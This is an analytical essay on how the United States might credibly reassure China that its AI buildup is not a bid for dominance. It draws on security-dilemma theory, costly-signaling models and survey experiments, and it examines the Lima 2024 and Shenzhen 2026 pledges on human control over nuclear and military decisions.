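# How the United States could reassure China that its AI buildup is not a bid for dominance

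## Why the American AI buildup can look like a bid for dominance

In international relations, reassurance means words or actions a state uses to try to convince a rival that it does not intend to threaten the rival's vital interests. The political scientist Kai He (2025), in *US-China Reassurance*, treats it as a complement to deterrence. A state can try to ease a rival's suspicions while also deterring it with a strong defense or the threat of punishment. Suspicions between the United States and China now extend to artificial intelligence (AI), where American companies and the US government are building capacity faster than any rival. The US government describes the effort as a race it has to win. Many in Beijing see it as a bid for hegemony, or *baquan*, a Chinese term for one great power's domination of others that is always pejorative.

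### The security dilemma

Both sides could sincerely want nothing beyond security and still end up in conflict. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response that leaves the first worse off too. John Herz wrote about this idea in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed it in 1978, according to He. Because each state reads the other's defenses as preparations to attack, He doubts that deterrence alone can keep the peace between two such states.

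Jervis also argued that the dilemma is more severe when attack has the advantage over defense, and when an observer cannot tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. For example, a fortress wall is clearly defensive, but a tank division can either hold a border or cross it.

The purpose of an AI system is even harder to judge from outside than that of a tank division. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow set of uses and leaves infrastructure that outsiders can observe, whereas algorithms that run a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of attack drones. To tell which job a system was doing, inspectors would need such close access that they might learn military and commercial secrets. Miles Brundage, an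 AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, doubts that signs visible from outside can by themselves distinguish civilian from military computing. A satellite photograph of a data center's cooling towers, for example, would look the same whether the chips inside were running a chatbot or a cyberattack.

It is much less clear whether AI also favors attack over defense. James Fearon, a political scientist and another contributor, points out that if AI made hacking much more effective, it would presumably also make it much easier to find and fix vulnerabilities. Nobody knows yet which effect would be larger, so a cautious defense ministry will probably plan for attackers to have the advantage.

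American companies, not the Pentagon, build the leading American AI systems, but this does little to reassure China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. Those analysts treated the company's ability as an extension of American state power. Ties between AI companies and the US government have since grown closer. The government has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a June 2026 presidential memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system that American troops depend on without prior approval. Any country's defense planners would want that rule, but Chinese analysts will still notice that it gives the American military more control over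 commercial technology.

### Staying ahead, denial and dominance

American debate tends to run together three aims that threaten China to very different degrees.

The mildest aim is to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed it in June 2026 when he named a Chinese lead as the greatest AI risk to the United States (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A government with this aim wants its own companies and forces to have the best systems. It can succeed while China grows richer and better armed in absolute terms.

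Denial means keeping China from getting the technology, or the best of it. American export controls on advanced chips are meant to do this, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping them because looser rules would help Chinese laboratories close the gap with American models. Denial succeeds only if China ends up with less than it would otherwise have had, so China loses even if the United States never uses its lead against anyone.

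A state seeks dominance when it pursues enough power to dictate to its rivals or threaten their survival. A rival's pursuit of such power could make a nuclear-armed government desperate. The United States would have dominance over China if China could no longer refuse an American demand on something it regards as vital. China could still refuse if it were second in AI or short of chips, as long as its nuclear deterrent held.

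A state pursuing any of these aims would do many of the same things. It would build the largest data centers it could, recruit the best researchers, use the resulting AI in its armed forces, and quite possibly restrict what it sold to its main competitor. China can therefore watch the American buildup in detail and still learn little about how far the United States intends to go.

### Why Beijing could fear an advantage that may be impossible

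The worst reading of the buildup rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest, researchers at two AI policy institutes, use "trampling" for the extreme case, in which the United States would use such a lead to undermine another country's survival.

A state might use AI to achieve dominance in several steps. First, its developers build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Early gains then compound, turning a small lead over other countries into a large one. The state uses that lead to develop new weapons, devastating cyberattacks or sophisticated influence campaigns. Finally, it finds a way to escape nuclear retaliation. Dominance depends on this last step, because a rival that can still destroy the leading state's cities can still refuse its demands.

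Fearon argues that the last step would fail. To disarm a nuclear power in one blow, an attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right the first time, in an operation nobody can test under real conditions. The defender can cheaply make this harder by deploying decoys, choosing its moves at random and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other means of delivery, such as small nuclear devices that agents had smuggled into the attacker's cities beforehand. Patell and Guest are also far from sure that a decisive advantage is possible.

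If Chinese leaders accept this reasoning, they have less to fear. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if those beliefs are wrong. Beijing might have good reasons not to rely on Fearon's conclusion. His argument concerns what is likely, and a government that wrongly relied on it could lose everything. Neither Chinese nor American generals can test an American first strike. Fearon also allows that AI might weaken some countries' current retaliatory forces, which would set off a costly effort to restore them. Chinese readers can also find published arguments by American writers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks, that a monopoly on powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence.

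According to Patell and Guest, fear of trampling depends on three beliefs: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would want to use it to trample others. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner in Beijing puts the first at 40 percent, the second at 50 percent if the first is true, and the third at 50 percent if both are. The planner would then see a 10 percent chance of being trampled. If American reassurance cut only the last figure, from 50 to 25 percent, the total would fall to 5 percent. Reassurance could therefore help even if the planner still distrusted Washington, because an attack on American data centers might no longer seem worth the risk. It is much less likely to work on a planner who is certain of all three beliefs, and Patell and Guest concede that their proposals would probably not be enough in that case.

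China's leaders may not be frightened in this way. Mueller describes another possibility, in which Beijing lets the Americans pay for the breakthroughs, copies them quickly and expects to make better use of them. A government with that plan would send spies rather than destroy the data centers.

### What Beijing sees

Readers who suspect the United States of seeking dominance through AI can find support in its official language. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), issued that July under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with a statement by President Donald Trump calling on the country to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The government's web page for the plan describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order Trump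 issued that December, promises "dominance across many domains".

The plan's opening predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will reap military as well as economic benefits. This makes it harder for a generous reader to take "dominance" in the commercial sense that much of American business uses, which is having the largest market share and setting the standards everyone else adopts. Asia Times introduced the plan as a vision of a world under the control of American technology.

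American rhetoric about the AI race sharpened in 2026. In June, *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported on two senior members of Congress, Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks, under a headline that cast America as the superhero of the contest. In September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). Later that month, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The change brings into official speech a term that many researchers reserve for systems far beyond human ability, the same systems that appear in the argument about decisive advantage, though it doesn't commit anyone to any use of the technology. In December, the administration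 celebrated the expansion of a Taiwanese company's chip factories in Arizona under the headline *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (White House, 2026).

The phrase "AI supremacy" also circulates, but it is poor evidence of what Bessent intends because it was a reporter's paraphrase. On November 10, 2026, Bessent told an audience in New York that he wanted a constructive relationship with China and a dialogue that would prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) summarized the speech as a call to cooperate on risks "while competing for AI supremacy". That summary does show how a fairly conciliatory speech can reach readers abroad. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, had likewise chosen "supremacy" to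 describe the plan's goal.

American statements about AI dominance would matter less if the two countries had similar computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, which the chipmaker Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. It puts the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, with a wide 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the rooftop cooling units, then worked out how much electricity the machines inside could draw. They combined this with data on Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

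Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the world's largest, has about 14 times the capacity of China's Horinger site. Even at the top of its estimated range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028, and they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

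Comparing two data centers is an imperfect way to compare two countries, since a state could spread its computing over many smaller sites. But chip supply also suggests an American lead. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. That figure is also an imperfect measure of the national gap, since Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei is not China's only supplier. Somala and Bye name American export controls as a main reason Huawei is unlikely to catch up. From Beijing, the United States appears to be extending its own lead while holding China back, and to be calling the result dominance.

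### What Washington would gain from being believed

The most serious danger is preventive action, meaning sabotage or attack to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. Mueller lists possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build or finance them. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, covert sabotage or assassination. Guarding all of these targets would be expensive, and threats of retaliation deter less when the attacker expects to stay hidden. Reassurance aims to reduce the wish to attack. Patell and Guest warn that a government that feared for its survival might accept even a risk of nuclear war.

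Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. According to Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and colleagues rate the danger of preventive conflict high, while Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND rate it low. The second benefit does not depend on who is right. If China fears being dominated, it has a reason to develop and deploy AI recklessly to keep up, and Brundage argues that competition already pushes developers to cut corners on safety and security. The effects of accidents and stolen models would cross borders.

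Some Americans will object that reassurance is a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that it would benefit the United States, because a war with a near-equal would be ruinous even if the United States won. They add that during the Cold War Washington at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability instead of for victory over the Soviet Union. Their answer is persuasive when Washington gives up only the ability to trample others, but several measures would require it to give up more. Mueller notes that openness and shared technology may reassure a rival but also make it better able to attack, and that a country cannot leave itself vulnerable to reassure a rival and also protect itself fully.

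His easiest advice to follow is to stop overselling what AI will do for military power. The government could do this immediately, but AI companies would probably keep making the larger claims because they need investors.

Besides changing its tone, Washington could take four main measures. It could pledge that humans will keep control over weapons, which would address the fear of a first strike run by machines. It could disclose more about its military AI, so that Chinese planners have to guess less. It could narrow its chip controls to the uses it fears most, which would help distinguish denying China those uses from seeking dominance. And it could promise not to use an AI lead to threaten another state's survival, and try to bind later presidents to that promise. Pledges and promises are easy to make, however, so a government bent on dominance could make the same ones.

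## How a signal of restraint becomes believable

A pledge of restraint should change minds in Beijing only if a restrained government would be more likely to make it than a government that seeks dominance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows by how much. Let p be the prior, which here means the probability an observer in Beijing already gives to the idea that Washington seeks dominance. Let b be the chance that a dominance-seeking government would send a certain signal, and a the chance that a restrained government would send it. Once the signal arrives, the observer's new estimate, or posterior, should be:

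posterior = pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that an observer is 80 percent sure that Washington seeks dominance. Washington then declares that it has no such aim. This is cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice, so almost any government would make it, say 95 percent of restrained ones and 90 percent of dominance-seeking ones. The observer's suspicion falls only from 80 to 79 percent. Suppose Washington instead sends a costly signal by taking a step that would ruin a dominance-seeker's plans. If 60 percent of restrained governments would take that step but only 10 percent of dominance-seeking ones would, the observer's suspicion falls from 80 to 40 percent.

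The costly signal works because a restrained government is six times as likely to send it as one seeking dominance. The observer began with odds of 4 to 1 (80 percent) that Washington was seeking dominance, and the signal changes them to 4 to 6 (40 percent). An observer who starts out 95 percent sure has odds of 19 to 1, which the same signal changes to 19 to 6 (76 percent). A second, independent signal of equal strength would lower the figure to 35 percent. So a very suspicious observer can weigh a strong signal fairly and still conclude that Washington is probably seeking dominance.

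Doing nothing is also informative. If an observer who is 80 percent sure that Washington seeks dominance sees it pass up the costly signal, that suspicion should rise to 90 percent, because 90 percent of dominance-seeking governments would pass it up and only 40 percent of restrained ones would. On the figures above, refusing to make even the free declaration would raise suspicion to 89 percent, which may be why governments make declarations that nobody finds very convincing.

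Real signals are seldom independent. The same president might approve two concessions to get through one summit, and a government that had already sent one deceptive signal would have a reason to send another so that the first wasn't wasted. Suppose that, among governments that sent the first signal, 50 percent of those seeking dominance and 80 percent of the restrained ones would also send the second. The second signal would then lower suspicion only from 0.76 to 0.66.

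Beijing also sets the values of a and b. If a Chinese analyst thinks a cunning hegemon would be as likely as a restrained power to take the costly step, the step gives them no reason to change their mind.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their signals costly. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, the penalties a public imposes on leaders who fail to do what they said they would. Or they can sink costs by spending on something like mobilizing troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that these two methods differ both in when the government incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct changes that cost. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of cost.

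| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Installment | Later | None | Running that base year after year |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Bomb shelters, which make a threatened war less costly to fight |
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that audiences would punish it for breaking |

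Most real signals mix these costs. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade that was expensive to start and to maintain. He also evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base, which Quek counts as a reducible cost because it would have lowered American losses in a war. Mixing costs can change how a signal works. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) showed that mobilizing troops both sinks costs and ties hands, since it improves the odds of victory. This combination makes bluffing possible in a way that neither kind of cost does alone.

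In December 2017 Quek tested each kind of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over some territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to follow through. A high sunk cost raised the average rating from 3.42 to 4.27, and a high tied-hands cost raised it from 4.45 to 4.91. A low cost of either kind was no more convincing than no cost. Installment costs had little effect at any level. Only reducible costs raised the rating even when they were small, from 3.11 with no cost to 4.04 with a low cost and 4.95 with a high one.

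This suggests that a low-cost gesture may be no better than none, but the numbers should be read with caution. Even when a threat cost nothing, its rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on which kind of cost the question described. The wording thus changed ratings more than a high cost did in three of the four experiments. The respondents were also ordinary Americans, not Chinese planners. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, did study real decision makers, members of Israel's parliament, and found that both of Fearon's signals affected their judgments as well as the public's. But these were all signals of willingness to fight, and a signal of restraint has a difficulty of its own.

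### When the hostile government gains more from being believed

Patell and Guest reversed Fearon's game to study a United States that wants to prove it will not attack. In their version, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal that reduces its own payoff by m. China sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive war, which would reduce each side's payoff by c. If China waits, the United States gets a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to trample China. Trampling would raise an aggressive government's payoff by V_D but gain a restrained one nothing. It would reduce China's payoff by V_B, which is more than c.

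Suppose, again for illustration, that c is 10 and V_D is 50, and that Washington tries a sunk cost. China could learn something from the signal only if a restrained government would incur the cost and an aggressive one wouldn't. China would then attack any government that didn't incur it.

An aggressive government that refused to pay would therefore lose 10 in a war. If it paid, China would wait, and the government could later gain 50 by trampling China, so it is better off paying any price below 60. A restrained government gains only by avoiding the war, so it would pay at most 10. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive government is much too high for the restrained one. The same result holds for other numbers, because the aggressive government's limit is V_D + c and the restrained government's is only c. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the aggressive government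 would owe them whether or not it trampled China.

A government that is lying about its restraint has the most to gain from being believed, whereas in Fearon's setting it is the government that really means to fight.

Tying hands changes the calculation because the United States incurs the penalty, m, only if it tramples China. An aggressive government then gets V_D − m by trampling and zero by holding back, so it holds back if m is at least as large as V_D, which is 50 in the example. Reducible costs lead to the same condition, because the government recovers what it put up only by behaving well. Both kinds of government would send such a signal, so China would learn nothing about which one it faced. It could still wait, because even an aggressive government would now rather keep its word.

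Patell and Guest find one situation in which tied hands or reducible costs, but not sunk or installment costs, would also reveal intentions. An aggressive government might be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused and letting China catch up that it would prefer an early war to a binding promise. Its refusal to make the promise would then reveal that it was aggressive.

These results assume that both kinds of government lose the same amount by sending a signal. That is true when the signal is spending money, but not for many acts of restraint. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) mentions cuts in military spending, decisions to pass up easy chances to expand, and investment in mainly defensive technology. Such steps would deprive an expansionist state of conquests it wanted, while a state with no such plans would give up much less. This difference could justify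 the sixfold gap in the Bayesian example. The extreme case is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes a hostile act very hard or impossible later, whatever the state then wants.

### Costs and intentions that may not last

A penalty larger than V_D would be hard to arrange because the gains from a decisive advantage could be enormous. Under the power-shift problem, a cost that restrains the United States today may not restrain it once AI has made it far stronger. A sum that looks vast now could be trivial to an economy that AI had multiplied. Governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, but that would not deter a country that no longer needed deals. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if they came out ahead. They think some deterrent would remain, since ruling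 the world as a tyrant may be less attractive than prospering as an admired leader, but they don't expect it to be enough by itself.

The type-shift problem would arise even if the present American government were entirely sincere. Good intentions may not last, because new leaders take office and power changes the people who hold it. For example, Muammar al-Gadhafi sought and received American assurances against regime change before dismantling Libya's nuclear program, according to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021). In 2011, under a different president, the United States intervened militarily against his government.

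Patell and Guest add this possibility to their game by supposing that a restrained government turns aggressive with probability s before the advantage arrives. China can expect to lose s × V_B if it waits and c if it attacks, so it should wait only if s is no larger than c / V_B. If being trampled would be ten times as bad for China as a preventive war, it could tolerate no more than a 10 percent chance that Washington would turn aggressive, and a single presidential election might create more doubt than that.

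However, this assumes that the United States is certain to gain the advantage. The imaginary planner in Beijing described earlier saw only a 20 percent chance (half of 40 percent) of that. The expected loss from waiting is then only a fifth as large, so the planner could tolerate up to a 50 percent chance that Washington would want to trample China, which is also the planner's own estimate. Modest reassurance might therefore be enough to persuade the planner to wait.

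Uncertainty also eases the power-shift problem. If no decisive advantage appears, the United States will still need trade, allies and a good reputation, so breaking its promises will still hurt it. Beijing might also expect any American lead to be temporary, so the promises would have to hold only until China caught up. This effect could fade, though. Patell and Guest think the idea of a decisive advantage may worry governments more as AI improves.

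### Building trust in steps

The political scientist Andrew Kydd took a more hopeful view of reassurance and applied it to Mikhail Gorbachev's conduct at the end of the Cold War. In Kydd's model, two states that distrust each other can start with a small step. Yoder and Haynes set out the model with simple payoffs, in which each state either cooperates or defects. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it defects while the other cooperates, 0 if both defect, and −1 if it cooperates while the other defects. A hostile state instead gets 2 if it defects while the other cooperates and 1 if both cooperate, so it most prefers to exploit a cooperative partner.

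Kydd defines trust, t, as the probability that the other state is benign, so it equals one minus the suspicion in the Bayesian example. If the states met only once, a benign state's expected payoff would be 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating and t from defecting, so it should cooperate only if t is at least one half. At 80 percent suspicion, t is 0.2, so two benign states would both defect and be caught in the security dilemma.

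In Kydd's model, two states interact twice, with different stakes each time, so that the first round can act as a signal. If the first stakes are very low, a hostile state will cooperate to win trust and then exploit it when more is at stake. If they are very high, even a benign state will not risk cooperating. Benign states cooperate and hostile ones don't when the first stakes fall within a range between these extremes.

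With these payoffs, when trust (t) is below one half, the first stakes must be between 2t and 2t / (1 − 2t) times the later stakes. That range is 40 to 67 percent of the later stakes at 80 percent suspicion (t = 0.2), but only 10 to 11 percent at 95 percent suspicion (t = 0.05). The range never disappears, and Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a way to reassure each other, though a badly distrustful pair would have almost no room for error in setting the first stakes.

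Kydd's signal can work where Patell and Guest's sunk costs fail because a hostile state that cooperates at the first meeting gives up a gain that a benign state never wanted. But if a decisive advantage is at stake in the second meeting, it's hard to think of a first step worth 40 percent of it, and a hostile government would willingly take smaller ones. Yoder and Haynes cite later models in which reassurance remains possible while power is shifting, but a shift that leaves one side entirely unconstrained by the other is a much harder case.

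A laboratory experiment at Purdue University also tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. Players were paired at random and played for small sums of money. Each knew their own type, benign or hostile, but only the odds that their partner was benign, which were one third, one half or two thirds. When the first stakes were a fifth of the later ones, fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative opening moves came from benign players. When the first stakes were twice the later ones, nearly 85 percent did. Cooperation therefore became a stronger sign that a player was benign as it became riskier, and pairs of benign players did best at middling stakes, as Kydd predicted.

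Initial distrust did far more harm in the experiment than Kydd's model predicts. When players began with only a one-third chance that their partner was benign, pairs in which both players were benign still failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar may think less carefully than a foreign ministry, but they knew the payoffs and the exact odds, which a foreign ministry cannot know.

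### What a record of restraint is worth

Two survey experiments tested promises of restraint directly, with China making the promise. In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues gave 1,028 Americans a story set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to pressure American forces if Washington refuses, and says it wants peaceful relations. Some respondents read that China had kept a territorial deal with Vietnam, and others read that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions. The story also varied which side had military superiority in the region.

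The record of restraint raised belief in China's assurance by 0.34 points on a five-point scale. It did not make China's threat any less believable, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. Military superiority made the threat more believable, by 0.40 points, but lowered belief in the assurance by 0.18 points. If Chinese observers reason the same way, American strength makes American promises harder to believe, and Washington needs a record of restraint more than a weaker country would. However, the effect of such a record was modest, accounting for only about 2 percent of the variation in how far respondents believed the assurance.

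Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, noticed that respondents in this design might have been reacting to China's aggression in pressing Vietnam for more, rather than to its broken word. Takei therefore kept the behavior the same. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Reading this lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, but in Japan's by only 0.16.

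Breaking a promise damages a country's credibility, especially when the country is a rival. People in China are therefore likely to judge American lapses harshly. But the fear of losing credibility is less effective at holding the United States to its promises, because its allies, whose opinion it may value most, would probably be more forgiving. Takei also found no clear drop in respondents' willingness to work with a government that had broken its word.

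The evidence is mixed on whether citizens punish leaders who break promises of restraint. Takei describes two experiments, by Jack Levy and colleagues in 2015 and by Quek in 2017, in which citizens punished leaders for breaking commitments to stay out of a conflict or keep the peace. But when Takei and Phil Paolino repeated the Levy experiment in 2023, they did not find the same penalty. A public promise may therefore constrain an American president only weakly. None of these studies asked Chinese citizens or officials whether they would believe an American promise, which is what Washington most needs to know.

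### Five questions for each measure

The theory and the experiments suggest five questions to ask about any step Washington might take.

1. What would a dominance-seeking government do in the same place? If it would take the step anyway, perhaps to save money or prevent accidents, then a and b are nearly equal and suspicion should hardly move.
2. What does the measure cost? The size of the bill matters less than whether a government bent on dominance would find it harder to pay, or would have to pay it only for breaking its word.
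3. Can Beijing check it? If not, a dominance-seeking government could announce the step without taking it. Should that raise b from 0.1 to 0.5 in the first example, the costly signal would leave suspicion at 0.77 instead of 0.40.
4. How easily could Washington reverse it? A measure that the next president can cancel in an afternoon does little about the type-shift problem.
5. How did Beijing answer? Its reply is the best available evidence of how it read the signal, although Chinese leaders may have reasons to sound less reassured in public than they are, or more.

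## Pledges of human control over weapons, from Lima in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

On November 16, 2024, two months before leaving office, President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru, and the two agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

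Each government published a readout, or summary, of the meeting. The White House (2024) wrote that the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), used the same words, except for "stressed" in place of "affirmed". Governments normally choose their own words for a readout, so the match suggests that diplomats had agreed on the sentence beforehand. In both readouts, the sentence comes at the end of a passage on AI or just after one, though it does not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

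On other military uses of AI, the White House added that the leaders wanted to weigh the risks carefully and develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner". The ministry's first readout left this out, but less than four hours later its spokesperson issued *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which has a close equivalent of the American sentence.

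Washington made no concession at Lima, because it had already adopted the rule on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2024, a Biden memorandum also prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

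China had long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but that promise does not cover whether a human or a machine would decide to use them. GZERO Media notes that China had resisted a public declaration on AI and nuclear launch. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that Beijing had recently refused to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had lacked a year earlier, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California.

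Sullivan writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (January 2026) that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. In his view, Chinese officials are inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would be departing from Russia's position by discussing the subject with the United States. Sullivan has an interest in making the result sound hard-won, but China's refusal to sign the Seoul text supports his account.

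### What the Lima sentence leaves open

A leader's decision to launch comes near the end of a long process. Satellites and radars scan for incoming missiles, analysts judge whether a warning is real, planners draw up lists of targets, and advisers put a few options before the leader, who may have only minutes to choose. The Lima sentence covers only the leader's choice, so either country could use AI for every earlier step without breaking it.

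Those earlier steps can matter more than the final one. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If an AI system had done his job and passed the warning on as genuine, the decision to use nuclear weapons would still have been under human control, but Soviet leaders would have had much less reason to hesitate.

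The American policy of 2022 was broader than the Lima pledge because it also covered actions that inform the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima wording may have been the most both sides could accept.

Targeting is a more serious omission if the aim is to reassure China. American AI could search satellite images for China's mobile missile launchers or help track its submarines, and a president could personally order an attack on them. That would be the first strike Beijing fears, and it would comply with the Lima sentence. The sentence does not cover an attack on China's nuclear forces with conventional missiles or by hacking, even if no human approved it.

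### The two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in broader terms in September 2026, when they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said they would jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, China.

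The following day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the interview. Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

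These are three different rules. A rule about any military decision would apply even to a single drone choosing a target. A rule about major actions would leave minor ones to the machine, and somebody would have to decide which were major. The last version covers only the launch of an operation, so a commander could approve a campaign and then let software run it for days. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the presidents used at Lima, because it would cover an officer who watches a screen and could in theory intervene.

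It would be unfair to read a television interview like a treaty, but neither government appears to have published an agreed text or fact sheet that would settle which version is right. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The Chinese readout does not confirm any of Bessent's versions. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This was Xi's proposal about AI in general. The readout contains no reply from Trump on AI and no agreement about military decisions. It does include an agreement to draw up an action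 plan for the wider relationship, so Xinhua was willing to report some agreements.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. Its four points, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), include a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but do not mention AI. Russia's earlier opposition to language like Lima's might explain that omission, but not the one in the Chinese readout of Xi's separate meeting with Trump. Trump said he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but his statement is too vague to confirm what Bessent described.

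Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as an agreement. He counted it among the major achievements of a trip that, as Reuters put it, produced few tangible victories. Or Xi may have accepted the point in private, and Chinese officials may not have wanted to publish a commitment before working out what it would require of their armed forces. The Lima meeting is a reason to take the second explanation seriously, because China's first readout of that meeting also omitted military AI, and its spokesperson added the missing sentence within hours. China does not seem to have made a similar addition after Shenzhen.

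### Why a government seeking dominance might agree too

An aggressive president would want human control over nuclear weapons as much as a peaceful one would, because a machine given the launch decision might start a war at the wrong moment. The imaginary planner in Beijing who saw a 10 percent chance of American domination was worried about what people in Washington would choose to do, and those people could try to dominate China while keeping every pledge of human control.

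Both pledges mainly address a different danger, an accidental war caused by a machine's error. Preventing such a war would greatly benefit both countries. But a Chinese analyst who fully believed the Lima pledge would learn only that Washington was careful with its weapons, and a government can be careful and still seek dominance.

Washington probably learned more from the Lima statement than Beijing did. The American position was already public, so China learned little from hearing it again. China had previously refused to make such a statement, and it risked annoying Russia by making one with the United States. Its agreement was therefore a modestly credible signal to Washington, but American reassurance requires signals from Washington to Beijing.

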